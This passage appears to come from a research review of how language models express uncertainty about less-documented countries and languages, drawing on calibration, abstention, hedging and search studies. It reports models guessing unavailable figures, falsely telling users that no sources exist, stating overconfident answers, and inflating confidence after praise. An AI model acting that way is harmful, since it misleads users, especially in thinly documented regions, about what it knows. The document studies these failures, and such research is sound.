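Grimbly's seven models are all open and have at most 32 billion parameters. Newer models can have much smaller gaps. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tested 25 recent models that choose between fixed options, most of them built on Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8. The AUROC was 0.889 in English and averaged 0.867 in 13 other languages. Accuracy also differed little between languages, so a small accuracy gap again went with a small AUROC gap.

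Even so, the small difference in ranking mattered in practice. With errors held to 5%, the models could answer 85% of the questions in English, an average of 73% in the other languages, and 60% in Tamil. Similarly, in Indonesia's regional languages, calibration held up but the risk–coverage results got worse. A modest average difference can mean a larger one for someone who has to decide which answers to accept.

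Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. The models had to choose which of 59 purposes each request served. When someone asked for the time, OpenAI's model chose the right purpose with 98% confidence in English and 52% in Swahili.

Yao and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each language, allowing about 5% of errors. The share of requests the three models could handle was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. When they instead fixed the threshold at 90% confidence and adjusted every language to 75% accuracy, English still led by 7 to 9 points. That adjustment changes the proportion of right answers but not which requests they come from, so the remaining lead could still reflect requests that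 were harder to understand in other languages.

To check whether English led only because the other versions were translations, Yao and colleagues also used requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages and people then translated into English. Among the requests a model got right in both versions, the English one passed the 90% threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often. Translation from English therefore can't explain the whole difference. But the test measures whether a model understands a request, not whether it knows facts about where the speaker lives.

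## Whether models tell users when they are unsure about a place

Someone who asks a chatbot for Chad's fertility rate sees a number, a number with a hedge, or a refusal, but not the model's token probabilities. As the internal signals described earlier show, a model can have useful signs of doubt that don't appear in its answers, so whether those answers express doubt has to be tested separately.

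### An audit in which every number was a guess

In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), Hung asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, for eight figures about artificial intelligence in each of 213 countries and territories, 1,704 questions in all. They included private investment in AI, the number of patents granted and the size of the AI workforce. Every question asked for the 2025 value. Hung did the work in a two-day hackathon and sorted the answers by type, without checking whether any number was right:

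| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Admitted that it lacked the data, or reported that none was available | 44.0% |
| Discussed the subject without giving the figure | 43.8% |
| Gave a number or other specific fact | 11.4% |
| Objected to the question | 0.7% |

Hung defines the model's "knowledge rate" for a country as the share of questions it answered with a number. But Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so its training data could not have included any figure for 2025, and every number was a guess. The rate therefore measures how often the model guessed about a country rather than how much information it had. A model that always recognised the limits of its knowledge would have declined every question, about France as well as Chad, or given an older figure and stated that it was older.

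By that standard, Llama 3 was fairly cautious. Its hallucination rate would be 11.4% even if every number it gave was wrong. The four larger models in Hung's later audit refused fewer than 0.1% of questions, but that audit asked about past years, and the figures for those years could have been in the models' training data.

Refusals were most frequent for Sub-Saharan Africa, which has ten of the 30 countries with the highest refusal rates, including Chad. Another eight are in Latin America and the Caribbean. Hung treats this as a sign that the model neglects the Global South. It would be an encouraging sign for self-knowledge, because the model would be refusing more often where it probably had the least information, as the tracking view predicts.

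The pattern is too weak to support either interpretation. About 48 of the 213 countries and territories are in Sub-Saharan Africa, so a random list of 30 would include about seven of them, and a list with ten could easily arise by chance. Each country had eight questions, so one answer changes its refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points. Even if the model had been equally likely to refuse questions about every country, it would have refused at least six of the eight for about 17 countries by chance.

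The 20 countries for which the model gave the most numbers don't follow data coverage either. They include Australia and Spain but also Laos, Madagascar and Anguilla, a territory of about 15,000 people, and they don't include the United States or China. Angola is among both the most-refused and the most-answered countries. This can happen because many answers were neither refusals nor numbers, and the model gave fewer than one number per country on average. If it refused five questions about Angola and answered the other three with numbers, Angola would rank high on both lists.

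Whether the model gave a number depended more clearly on the subject of the question than on the country. It gave private investment figures for more than a quarter of countries, but patent figures for only about one in twenty.

The audit also shows that refusals can mislead. Hung counts "I do not have access to this data" and "No reliable sources exist for this specific metric" as the same kind of honest ignorance, but a user who is told that no sources exist has little reason to look elsewhere. Hung compiled his dataset from 11 AI databases and websites, so at least some of the figures were available. A false claim that nobody collects a statistic is also easier to believe about Chad than about France. The vague answers were misleading in a milder way. One described Afghanistan's technology industry as "in early stages", which gives no false number but leaves out that the model lacked the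 real one.

### Benchmarks that penalise guessing

Hung's prompt gave the model no reason to withhold an answer, whereas AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers. Some hedged answers avoid this penalty. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but that it "could have been" either of two philosophers, the grader counts this as not answering.

Many leading models guess anyway:

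| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 4% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is derived from two others that Artificial Analysis publishes. The model gets 79% of the questions right, which is 67 percentage points more than it gets wrong, so it gets about 12% wrong. Of the 21 questions in every 100 that it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer to about 12. Rates from the two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others in October 2026.

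How often a company's models guess when they don't have the answer can change a lot from one release to the next. GPT-6 Astra guessed at little more than half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, guessed more often than Claude Fable 5, although it also answered slightly more questions correctly, at 67.2% against 65.4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its wrong answers rose from about 22 to about 24 in every 100 questions. Differences this large between similar models suggest that abstention depends heavily on how a company trains a model, and not only on the text it learned from.

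None of this shows whether models guess more about some regions than others. Artificial Analysis reports results for six professional fields, and splits its software results by programming language, but it doesn't report results by country. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that many of the sources for them come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. They published a tenth of the original questions. Anyone could sort these by country, but they warn that the sample is too small to give reliable results even for a whole field.

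A model could have a low overall hallucination rate but still often make up answers about one region. Suppose 5% of the questions that a model can't answer are about Africa. If it makes up answers to 40% of those and 2% of the rest, its overall rate is only about 4%.

Other major benchmarks have the same gap. Google DeepMind (2025) ranks models on its FACTS tests by type of task, such as recalling facts from memory or finding them through search. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other subjects. Each description had to include three particular facts. A model earns one point for each correct fact, one point for saying it doesn't recognise the subject, and nothing if it describes the wrong thing. Abstaining is therefore the better choice unless the model would on average get more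 than one fact right.

Robertson and colleagues balance their sample by type of subject, not by country. But they estimate each question's difficulty from signs of fame, such as Wikipedia page views, and from how often models get that kind of fact right. A tester could use these estimates to compare a Chadian musician with an equally obscure French one.

No major benchmark appears to publish how often models decline to answer questions about each region. The tests that do compare regions, such as TiEBe, mostly give models no credit for declining.

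### Answers that sound certain

A model that answers a question can also express how sure it is, with phrases such as "I think it's" and "I'm 100% sure". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* examines how reliably models use these phrases and how people respond to them. The researchers gave three models 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with examples showing how to include a phrase of certainty or doubt. Annotators rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on those ratings did the same for two Llama models.

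As noted earlier, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its overall error rate on the same exam, measured separately, was 19% in English and 24% in Mandarin. Strongly worded answers were therefore more accurate than its answers overall in both languages, but the difference was smaller in Mandarin. One reason is that GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and only 42% of its English ones. Mandarin speakers also tend to use more emphatic phrases than English speakers, so the model may have been following that habit rather than expressing greater certainty.

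Strong wording from the smaller Llama model was sometimes no guide to whether an answer was correct. In German, 77% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, the same as its overall error rate.

Confident phrasing does harm only if people believe it, so the researchers tested whether they do. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Each question was followed by the beginning of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up. Each saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced so few expressions of doubt in it.

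| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The last two rows show the estimated risk that a strongly worded answer is wrong and that someone relies on it. This is the share of such answers that were wrong multiplied by the share that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk was about 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. In real use, people also see the whole answer and may notice that it looks wrong.

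GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. But the same people who took English hedges as a reason for caution were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is an ordinary part of polite speech. A developer who only counted hedges would therefore overestimate how much warning Japanese users were getting.

Most answers include no phrase about how certain they are, because models rarely add one unless asked to. The researchers report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. An answer that simply gives a figure for Chad's fertility rate is therefore the most common kind, and also the kind people are most likely to trust.

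The study's finding about hedges is relevant to underrepresented regions because a phrase that makes an English speaker cautious may not have the same effect in Hausa or Marathi. However, the study doesn't compare places, and all five languages it covers have plenty of text online.

### Two accounts of honesty

If a model warns users that it is unsure less often about Chad than about France, one might call it less honest about Chad. Whether that is fair depends on what honesty requires of a model.

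On a *faithfulness account*, a model should express as much confidence as it has internally. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) starts from this requirement. A model can meet it and still be wrong, just as a witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car is mistaken but not dishonest. If the witness claims to be certain despite private doubts, however, they mislead the court even if the colour turns out to be right.

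A *warrant account* is stricter, because a model fails whenever it is more confident than its accuracy justifies. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and only 40 are right, it fails regardless of what was happening inside it, because the user is misled either way. A developer can also measure a model's accuracy and discover that its confidence is too high, so overconfidence is more like a defect the developer didn't check for than an honest mistake.

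A mismatch between a model's wording and its internal certainty is easily confused with a mismatch between its wording and its accuracy. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) defines its problem as the first, but its abstract reports the second.

The two accounts can disagree about the same regional gap. Suppose two models behave identically on questions about France but differ on Chad:

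| | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Accuracy | Stated minus internal | Stated minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, both models | 90% | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Chad, Model A | 85% | 80% | 40% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Chad, Model B | 85% | 45% | 40% | 40 points | 45 points |

On the warrant account, both models are much less honest about Chad than about France. On the faithfulness account, only Model B is, because Model A reports its internal confidence about as accurately for Chad as for France. A user in Chad couldn't tell the two models apart, but a developer would have to fix them differently. Model B already has a good internal signal that it only has to report, while Model A has no good signal to report.

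The faithfulness account also has a problem, because a model has no single internal level of confidence. Its token probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers and the patterns in its internal state can each indicate a different level. The confidence a model expresses could therefore match one of these signals but not another.

### Stated and internal confidence in 30 models

A model is unfaithful about Chad in particular only if its stated confidence differs more from its internal confidence on questions about Chad than on questions about other places. Faithfulness is generally low. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed options, including general-knowledge exam questions. They asked each model to rate its confidence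 in its answer from 0 to 10, then compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

Across individual questions, the correlation between a model's rating and the probability it gave its answer was very weak, at 0.135 on average.

This is partly because the ratings hardly varied. Smaller models often gave an 8 or a 10 whatever the question, so their ratings couldn't follow changes in token probability. In larger instruction-tuned models, the token probabilities also varied little, clustering near 100%.

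Instruction tuning made models much worse on the warrant account, because their ratings became a worse guide to accuracy. The ratings' average expected calibration error was 0.191 in base models, which lack this tuning, and 0.287 in tuned ones. Tuning also made models slightly worse on the faithfulness account. Their ratings were on average 0.271 away from the token probabilities, against 0.241 in base models. The correlation between ratings and token probabilities was slightly higher in tuned models, 0.172 against 0.118, but this difference could be chance.

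Users can't fix the problem by asking models to be more honest. Zhang and colleagues told the models to base their confidence ratings on their own probabilities, but the ratings did not match the probabilities significantly better. When they put praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the question, the models reported higher confidence, and their ratings followed the probabilities less closely.

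A low correlation doesn't prove that stated confidence is useless, or that it is the less reliable measure. Zhang and colleagues stress that token probabilities are often miscalibrated and don't truly measure uncertainty. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, they sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%, so stated confidence contained some useful information.

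Difficulty may also affect how closely models' ratings follow their token probabilities. For 20 of the 29 models that Zhang and colleagues could compare, the two matched more closely on easier tasks, although the size of the effect was very uncertain. If the effect is real, models' ratings would be less faithful on questions about Chad simply because those questions are harder for them, and the same would happen with equally hard questions about France. The study doesn't divide its questions by region, so it can't test this.

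### Judging the regional evidence

On the warrant account, the evidence for a regional failure is stronger for languages than for places. In Grimbly's study, stated confidence percentages were much worse calibrated in African languages than in English. For places, the closest evidence is the high error Kale found on local Marathi questions, but those questions were probably also more obscure. Llama 3's guesses about 2025 count as failures on this account when it gave them without a warning, but Hung's results are too noisy to show that it fails more often for some regions.

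Grimbly's results are also relevant to the faithfulness account, because they include both stated percentages and token probabilities. The two had the same calibration error in English, but in African languages the error of the stated percentages was 0.13 higher. If the models were overconfident throughout, their stated confidence in African languages was about 13 points higher than their token probabilities. Qwen2.5 32B showed almost none of this extra error, so using an African language doesn't always cause it.

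Aijaz and colleagues' study of Arab culture gives a different result. The models often didn't express uncertainty that a classifier could detect in their internal states, which looks like a clear failure if they are judged on faithfulness. But they hedged less in English, the better documented language, than in Arabic, so models are not always less honest in languages with less text.

It is also debatable whether a model is withholding a signal that researchers can read inside it. A trained classifier may pick up a pattern that doesn't affect the model's choice of words, much as a blood test may detect an illness that the patient can't feel. Experiments by Ferrando and colleagues suggest that some of these signals do affect at least whether a model declines to answer.

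The two accounts differ most sharply on errors about familiar names. Cheang and colleagues found that such errors can look much like correct recall inside the model. If the name "Chad" leads a model to a plausible but wrong figure in this way, the model may have no uncertainty to report. It would then be sincerely wrong, like Model A, and training it to express uncertainty would not help.

Nobody appears to have recorded both stated and internal confidence on matched questions about well-documented and thinly documented countries, so the faithfulness account can't yet be applied to places. Such a study would be straightforward with open models. Where companies withhold token probabilities, outsiders could compare stated confidence with self-consistency instead. If a model states 95% confidence in its figure for Chad's fertility rate but gives a different figure each time, it would be overstating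 its confidence by that measure, whatever the correct figure is.

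## Whether search and recalibration close the gap

Chatbots now often search the web before they answer, so what a model learned about Chad in training may matter less than whether it can find the right page. Search could narrow the accuracy gap and reduce how often a model has to recognise that it doesn't know something. In the WorldBench test, one model with search did almost as well on poor countries as on rich ones.

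News provides more recent evidence. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots with search for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from that day's articles at each of six BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions. All the models had finished training before these events. Even so, four of the six got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. These are the averages over all six:

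| BBC service | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| US and Canada (English) | 91.3% |
| Turkish | 90.0% |
| Russian | 89.9% |
| Arabic | 89.2% |
| Africa (French) | 88.9% |
| Hindi | 79.3% |

The African service was only 2.4 points behind the American one. In TiEBe, which tested memory of news events, more than half of the countries were at least 20 points behind the United States. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, the models answered only 51% to 61% of the American questions correctly, so most of their success depended on search.

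The conditions were favourable, however, because BBC articles are easy to find online and answer options help a model that has found only part of the story. When the researchers also asked the questions without options on one later day, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

### Why search helped less in Hindi

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, and for GPT-5 the gap seems to have come from search. Without search, it got about 60% of the Hindi questions and 58% of the American ones right. Search added about 15 points on the Hindi questions and 31 on the American ones.

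Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the causes of all 1,497 errors across the six services. Two kinds of retrieval failure made up 71.5% of the errors. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material, and in 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. In one Hindi example, the BBC article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%.

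An answer like this may fairly summarise a real source that counts sailors differently, so not every such error would mislead a user. But the user would get no sign that the local report gave another figure. A link does little to warn them, since GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its responses but answered only 85.0% of the questions correctly.

Suzgun and colleagues suspect that English pages are crowding out Hindi ones. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. This is weak evidence about the cause, because English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations. The chatbots also relied on English sources for Russian questions, yet their accuracy in Russian was close to that in English. For those questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together were cited more than twice as often as the leading Russian outlet. Search engines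 may instead index Hindi pages less well.

Two features of the test could have exaggerated the gap. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled worse in every language, although even among education stories they did worse in Hindi. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages.

Search also didn't make the chatbots good at noticing when a question had no valid answer. The researchers changed one fact in each of a set of American news questions and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70% across the four chatbots tested. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Nobody has repeated this test with news from other regions, so the results don't show whether the problem is worse there.

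### Fact-checking with and without the right page

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, separated the ability to find a source from the ability to use it. They took 600 news statements, 100 from each of six world regions and half of them false, and asked three models from 2024 to label each one true, false or unclear. The models first worked from memory, then with a tool for looking things up on Wikipedia, and finally with the article that settled the matter. These are the shares of correct labels:

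| Model | Region | Memory | Wikipedia | Right article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | North | 74.7% | 42.3% | 99.7% |
| | South | 55.3% | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | North | 92.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| | South | 77.7% | 34.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | North | 89.0% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| | South | 75.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |

When the models had the right article, each was about 99% accurate overall and the regional gap almost disappeared. This is an upper limit on how much search can help, because the article for each false statement was a professional fact-check explaining why the statement was false. Such an article often won't exist for users in countries with few fact-checkers.

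Access to Wikipedia made all three models less accurate. Claude lost 29 points on the North and 44 on the South, and Llama lost 1 and 3. GPT-4o lost about 32 points on both, although this was a larger share of its score for the South.

These losses look less alarming once "unclear" labels are separated from wrong verdicts, because Coelho and colleagues count both as incorrect. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o's "unclear" labels rose from 184 to 396, while its wrong verdicts fell from 26 to 7. Claude's rose from 49 to 285, while its wrong verdicts fell from 42 to 24. The tool made both models more cautious, perhaps because Wikipedia seldom covers individual news claims.

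The paper doesn't break down the "unclear" labels by region, but its totals limit how many each region could have. GPT-4o labelled 70 of the 300 southern statements correctly and gave at most seven wrong verdicts, so it answered "unclear" to at least 223 southern statements, compared with at most 173 northern ones. By the same reasoning, Claude answered "unclear" to at least 174 southern statements and at most 111 northern ones. Both models therefore answered "unclear" more often for the region where they were less accurate, as the tracking view predicts.

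That caution halved GPT-4o's correct verdicts, from 390 to 197. Llama, by contrast, gave only 24 "unclear" labels in all, so it must have been wrong about at least 60 southern statements and at most 35 northern ones. Users checking southern claims with Llama would have seen more wrong verdicts than those checking northern claims, with hardly any warnings.

Current search tools are better than the one in this study, which could open only Wikipedia pages and required the model to request long ones by section heading. While checking a quotation attributed to Vladimir Putin, GPT-4o requested two sections that didn't exist before it found one it could read.

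### Searching only when unsure

Searching takes time and money, so some systems search only when the model's confidence is low. Such a system won't look up an answer that the model is wrongly sure of. Some chatbots leave part of this decision to the user. Claude's published instructions, which Suzgun and colleagues quote, told it to admit uncertainty and mention that the user could turn on web search, so a user would get that advice only if Claude recognised that it was uncertain.

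She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested automatic search of this kind on medical questions. The model Qwen2.5-32B first answered from memory. If the probability of its chosen option exceeded that of the runner-up by a set margin, the system kept the answer. Otherwise, it added five documents to the prompt and asked again. The researchers ran the test on 500 questions from each of three exams:

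| Exam | From memory | Always searching | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| General medicine and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on the two exams where search hardly mattered, but no better than chance on the specialist exam, where search helped most. A smaller run of 200 specialist questions also tested self-consistency and stated confidence. Searching only when one of these signals was low gave at most 19.0% correct answers, compared with 27.0% for searching every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same problem. It got 41% of the specialist questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.408, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

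She and colleagues recommend always searching when nobody has checked a model's confidence on the subject. In their test, search corrected 66 of the 500 specialist answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. Their figures support always searching even for a model that knows exactly which of its answers are right. By searching only for the others, it would have scored about 28%, just two points more than by always searching.

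The study doesn't compare regions, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions about Chad wrong from memory, and search never spoils a right answer. The number of errors that remain depends both on how many of the wrong answers trigger a search and on how often the search finds the right page:

| When the system searches | Wrong answers it looks up | Errors left if search fixes 90% | Errors left if search fixes 50% |
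|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 6 | 30 |
| When unsure, and the model doubts most of its errors | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| When unsure, and the model is sure of most of its errors | 10 | 51 | 55 |

If the compounding view is right, questions about Chad would often be in the last row, and even an excellent search engine would do little for them. Always searching means a model doesn't have to recognise what it doesn't know, but it can't make up for pages that are missing or hard to find. The Hindi results suggest that such pages are a real problem for some users. None of these studies tested whether models skip necessary searches more often for some countries, so that remains a prediction.

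### Adjusting the confidence scores

Recalibration could bring a model's stated confidence about Chad closer to its actual accuracy, but as Grimbly's African results showed, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Grimbly and her colleagues tried five corrections on the specialist exam, including some that could change the ranking. The best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507.

An operator can instead set a separate confidence threshold for each group of users, as Yao and colleagues did for each language with a 5% error target. They set each threshold on about 500 voice-assistant requests and checked it on another 500. The error rate exceeded 5% about half the time, as expected from a threshold with no safety margin. A stricter statistical procedure could guarantee the limit in more than half of cases, but only for two of the three models and with at least 300 labelled requests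 per language. Doing the same for countries would require writing and verifying hundreds of questions about each one, and reliable sources for those questions are scarcest for the countries with the least text.

Translating the requests into English took fewer resources. Before translation, when the models answered a request correctly in both languages, their confidence passed a fixed 90% threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often for the English version. Translation cut this difference to about one point. English was still ahead when the researchers held the error rate at 5%, so translation raised the models' confidence more than it improved the choice of which answers to trust.

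Translation can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a reasoning test with questions written by native speakers, translating the questions into English improved accuracy on mathematics but made almost no difference, on average, to accuracy on questions about local culture.

### Comparing answers across languages

Other methods aim to give the model new information about which of its answers are wrong. Researchers have tested these methods on questions in different languages, but not on questions about different places, so it is still unknown whether they help with underrepresented regions.

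A model may be more likely to be right if it gives the same answer in several languages. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, built a procedure on this idea. A program translates the question into six other languages, asks the model each version and translates the answers back. It chooses the answer most similar to the others and uses the degree of agreement as the model's confidence. If the agreement is too low, it declines to answer.

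Duwal tried this on 200 translated exam questions in each of six languages. The best score rose by 71% in Bengali, 20% in Swahili and 16% in English, but fell by 12% in Japanese and 25% in Yorùbá. Duwal suggests that poor machine translation explains the loss in Yorùbá.

The Bengali gain is less impressive than it looks. Without the procedure, no model got more than 24.5% of the Bengali questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The grading program compared the wording of answers, so it may have rejected correct ones. The score also rewards abstention in a way that favours the new method:

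score = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all questions × share of questions answered

A model that answers every question and gets 24.5% right scores 0.245. If it declined a quarter of the questions at random, it would score 0.28, a gain of 14% that requires no self-knowledge. The comparison also favours the procedure because Duwal compared the best of 15 combinations of model and helper languages with the best of only five models.

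In 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed having the model comment on its own answer in several related languages, then decide whether the answer was right. Because the comments can be wrong, *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on whether to use them. The model judges its answer three times without comments and three times with comments in each language. The method then measures how far the judgements made without comments are from an even split between right and wrong. If the comments in any language shift the judgements by more than that, the model decides by a majority vote over the judgements it made with comments. Otherwise, it ignores the comments.

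Sun and colleagues tested this on translated exam and common-sense questions in eight languages. They counted a decision as correct if the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one. On the exam questions, GPT-4o made the correct decision 50.4% of the time when it reviewed its own answer, 72.5% with Feng's method and 73.8% with the new check. Most of the improvement therefore came from the comments in other languages. The new check helped more in Telugu, raising the score from 60.5% to 66.0%, but it lowered the score in Italian by two points.

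Accuracy affects this measure too. A model that gets 30% of questions right could make the correct decision 70% of the time by declining every question, so a high score in a language it handles poorly doesn't prove good self-knowledge.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss errors about places, as self-consistency can, because a model whose training data hardly mentions a Chadian town may make the same wrong guess in French, Arabic and English. This comparison should work better when a fact is well documented in one language and missing in another.

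### Reasoning in English

It is simpler to leave the question in its original language and ask the model to reason in English. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions in 22 languages. Reasoning in English closed the gap in these estimates between languages with little text and those with a lot. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the models mostly understood the questions but had trouble generating text in the weaker language.

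This is the most encouraging result for people who ask questions in Hausa or Marathi, because they only need to change the prompt. It may not work for every model. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that the benefit of English prompts varied between models, and that showing a question in two languages at once sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, especially in languages with little data. The approach also doesn't help people who already ask about Chad in English.

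The best signal may depend on model size. Alfarano and colleagues found that token probabilities worked better in small models and stated confidence worked better in large ones. That would help users of large commercial chatbots, who can see only stated confidence.

### Reading doubt inside the model

A *probe* is a classifier that reads a model's internal state, like the one Aijaz and colleagues trained. Training one normally requires many graded answers, which are scarce in most languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes on French questions alone and tested them on the same questions in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe calculates:

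confidence = σ(v · h + b)

Here h is a weighted average of the model's internal state across its layers, v and b are numbers learned from the French answers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The middle layers mattered most. This fits *Beyond the Final Layer*, whose correction method, LACE, chooses a different combination of layers for each language and needs no training.

These are results for Qwen3 8B on translated trivia questions. The last two columns use the probability of the answer's wording, adjusted for length:

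| Language | Probe, AUROC | Probe, ECE | Token probability, AUROC | Token probability, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The French probe worked as well in Spanish as in French, but was much worse at ranking answers in Japanese. Its main advantage over token probabilities was calibration. Token probabilities ranked answers about as well as the probe did in Spanish and Russian, and far better in Japanese, so they would be the better signal in Japanese if there were enough graded answers to recalibrate them. The probe is mainly useful in languages without those graded answers.

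Kyriakou and colleagues expect worse results in the languages with the least text, which their tests did not include. They also found that a probe's calibration depended on how similar the model's accuracy was in the two languages. On translated exam questions, where Qwen3 got 27% right in French and 22% in Russian, the probe's expected calibration error was 0.42 in Russian.

The same problem could arise with places. Suppose a developer trained a probe on questions about France, where a model gets 80% right, and then used it on questions about Chad, where the model gets 40% right. If all the questions were in English, the probe might still rank the answers well. But if its confidence scores reflected the high accuracy on France, they would be too high for the answers about Chad.
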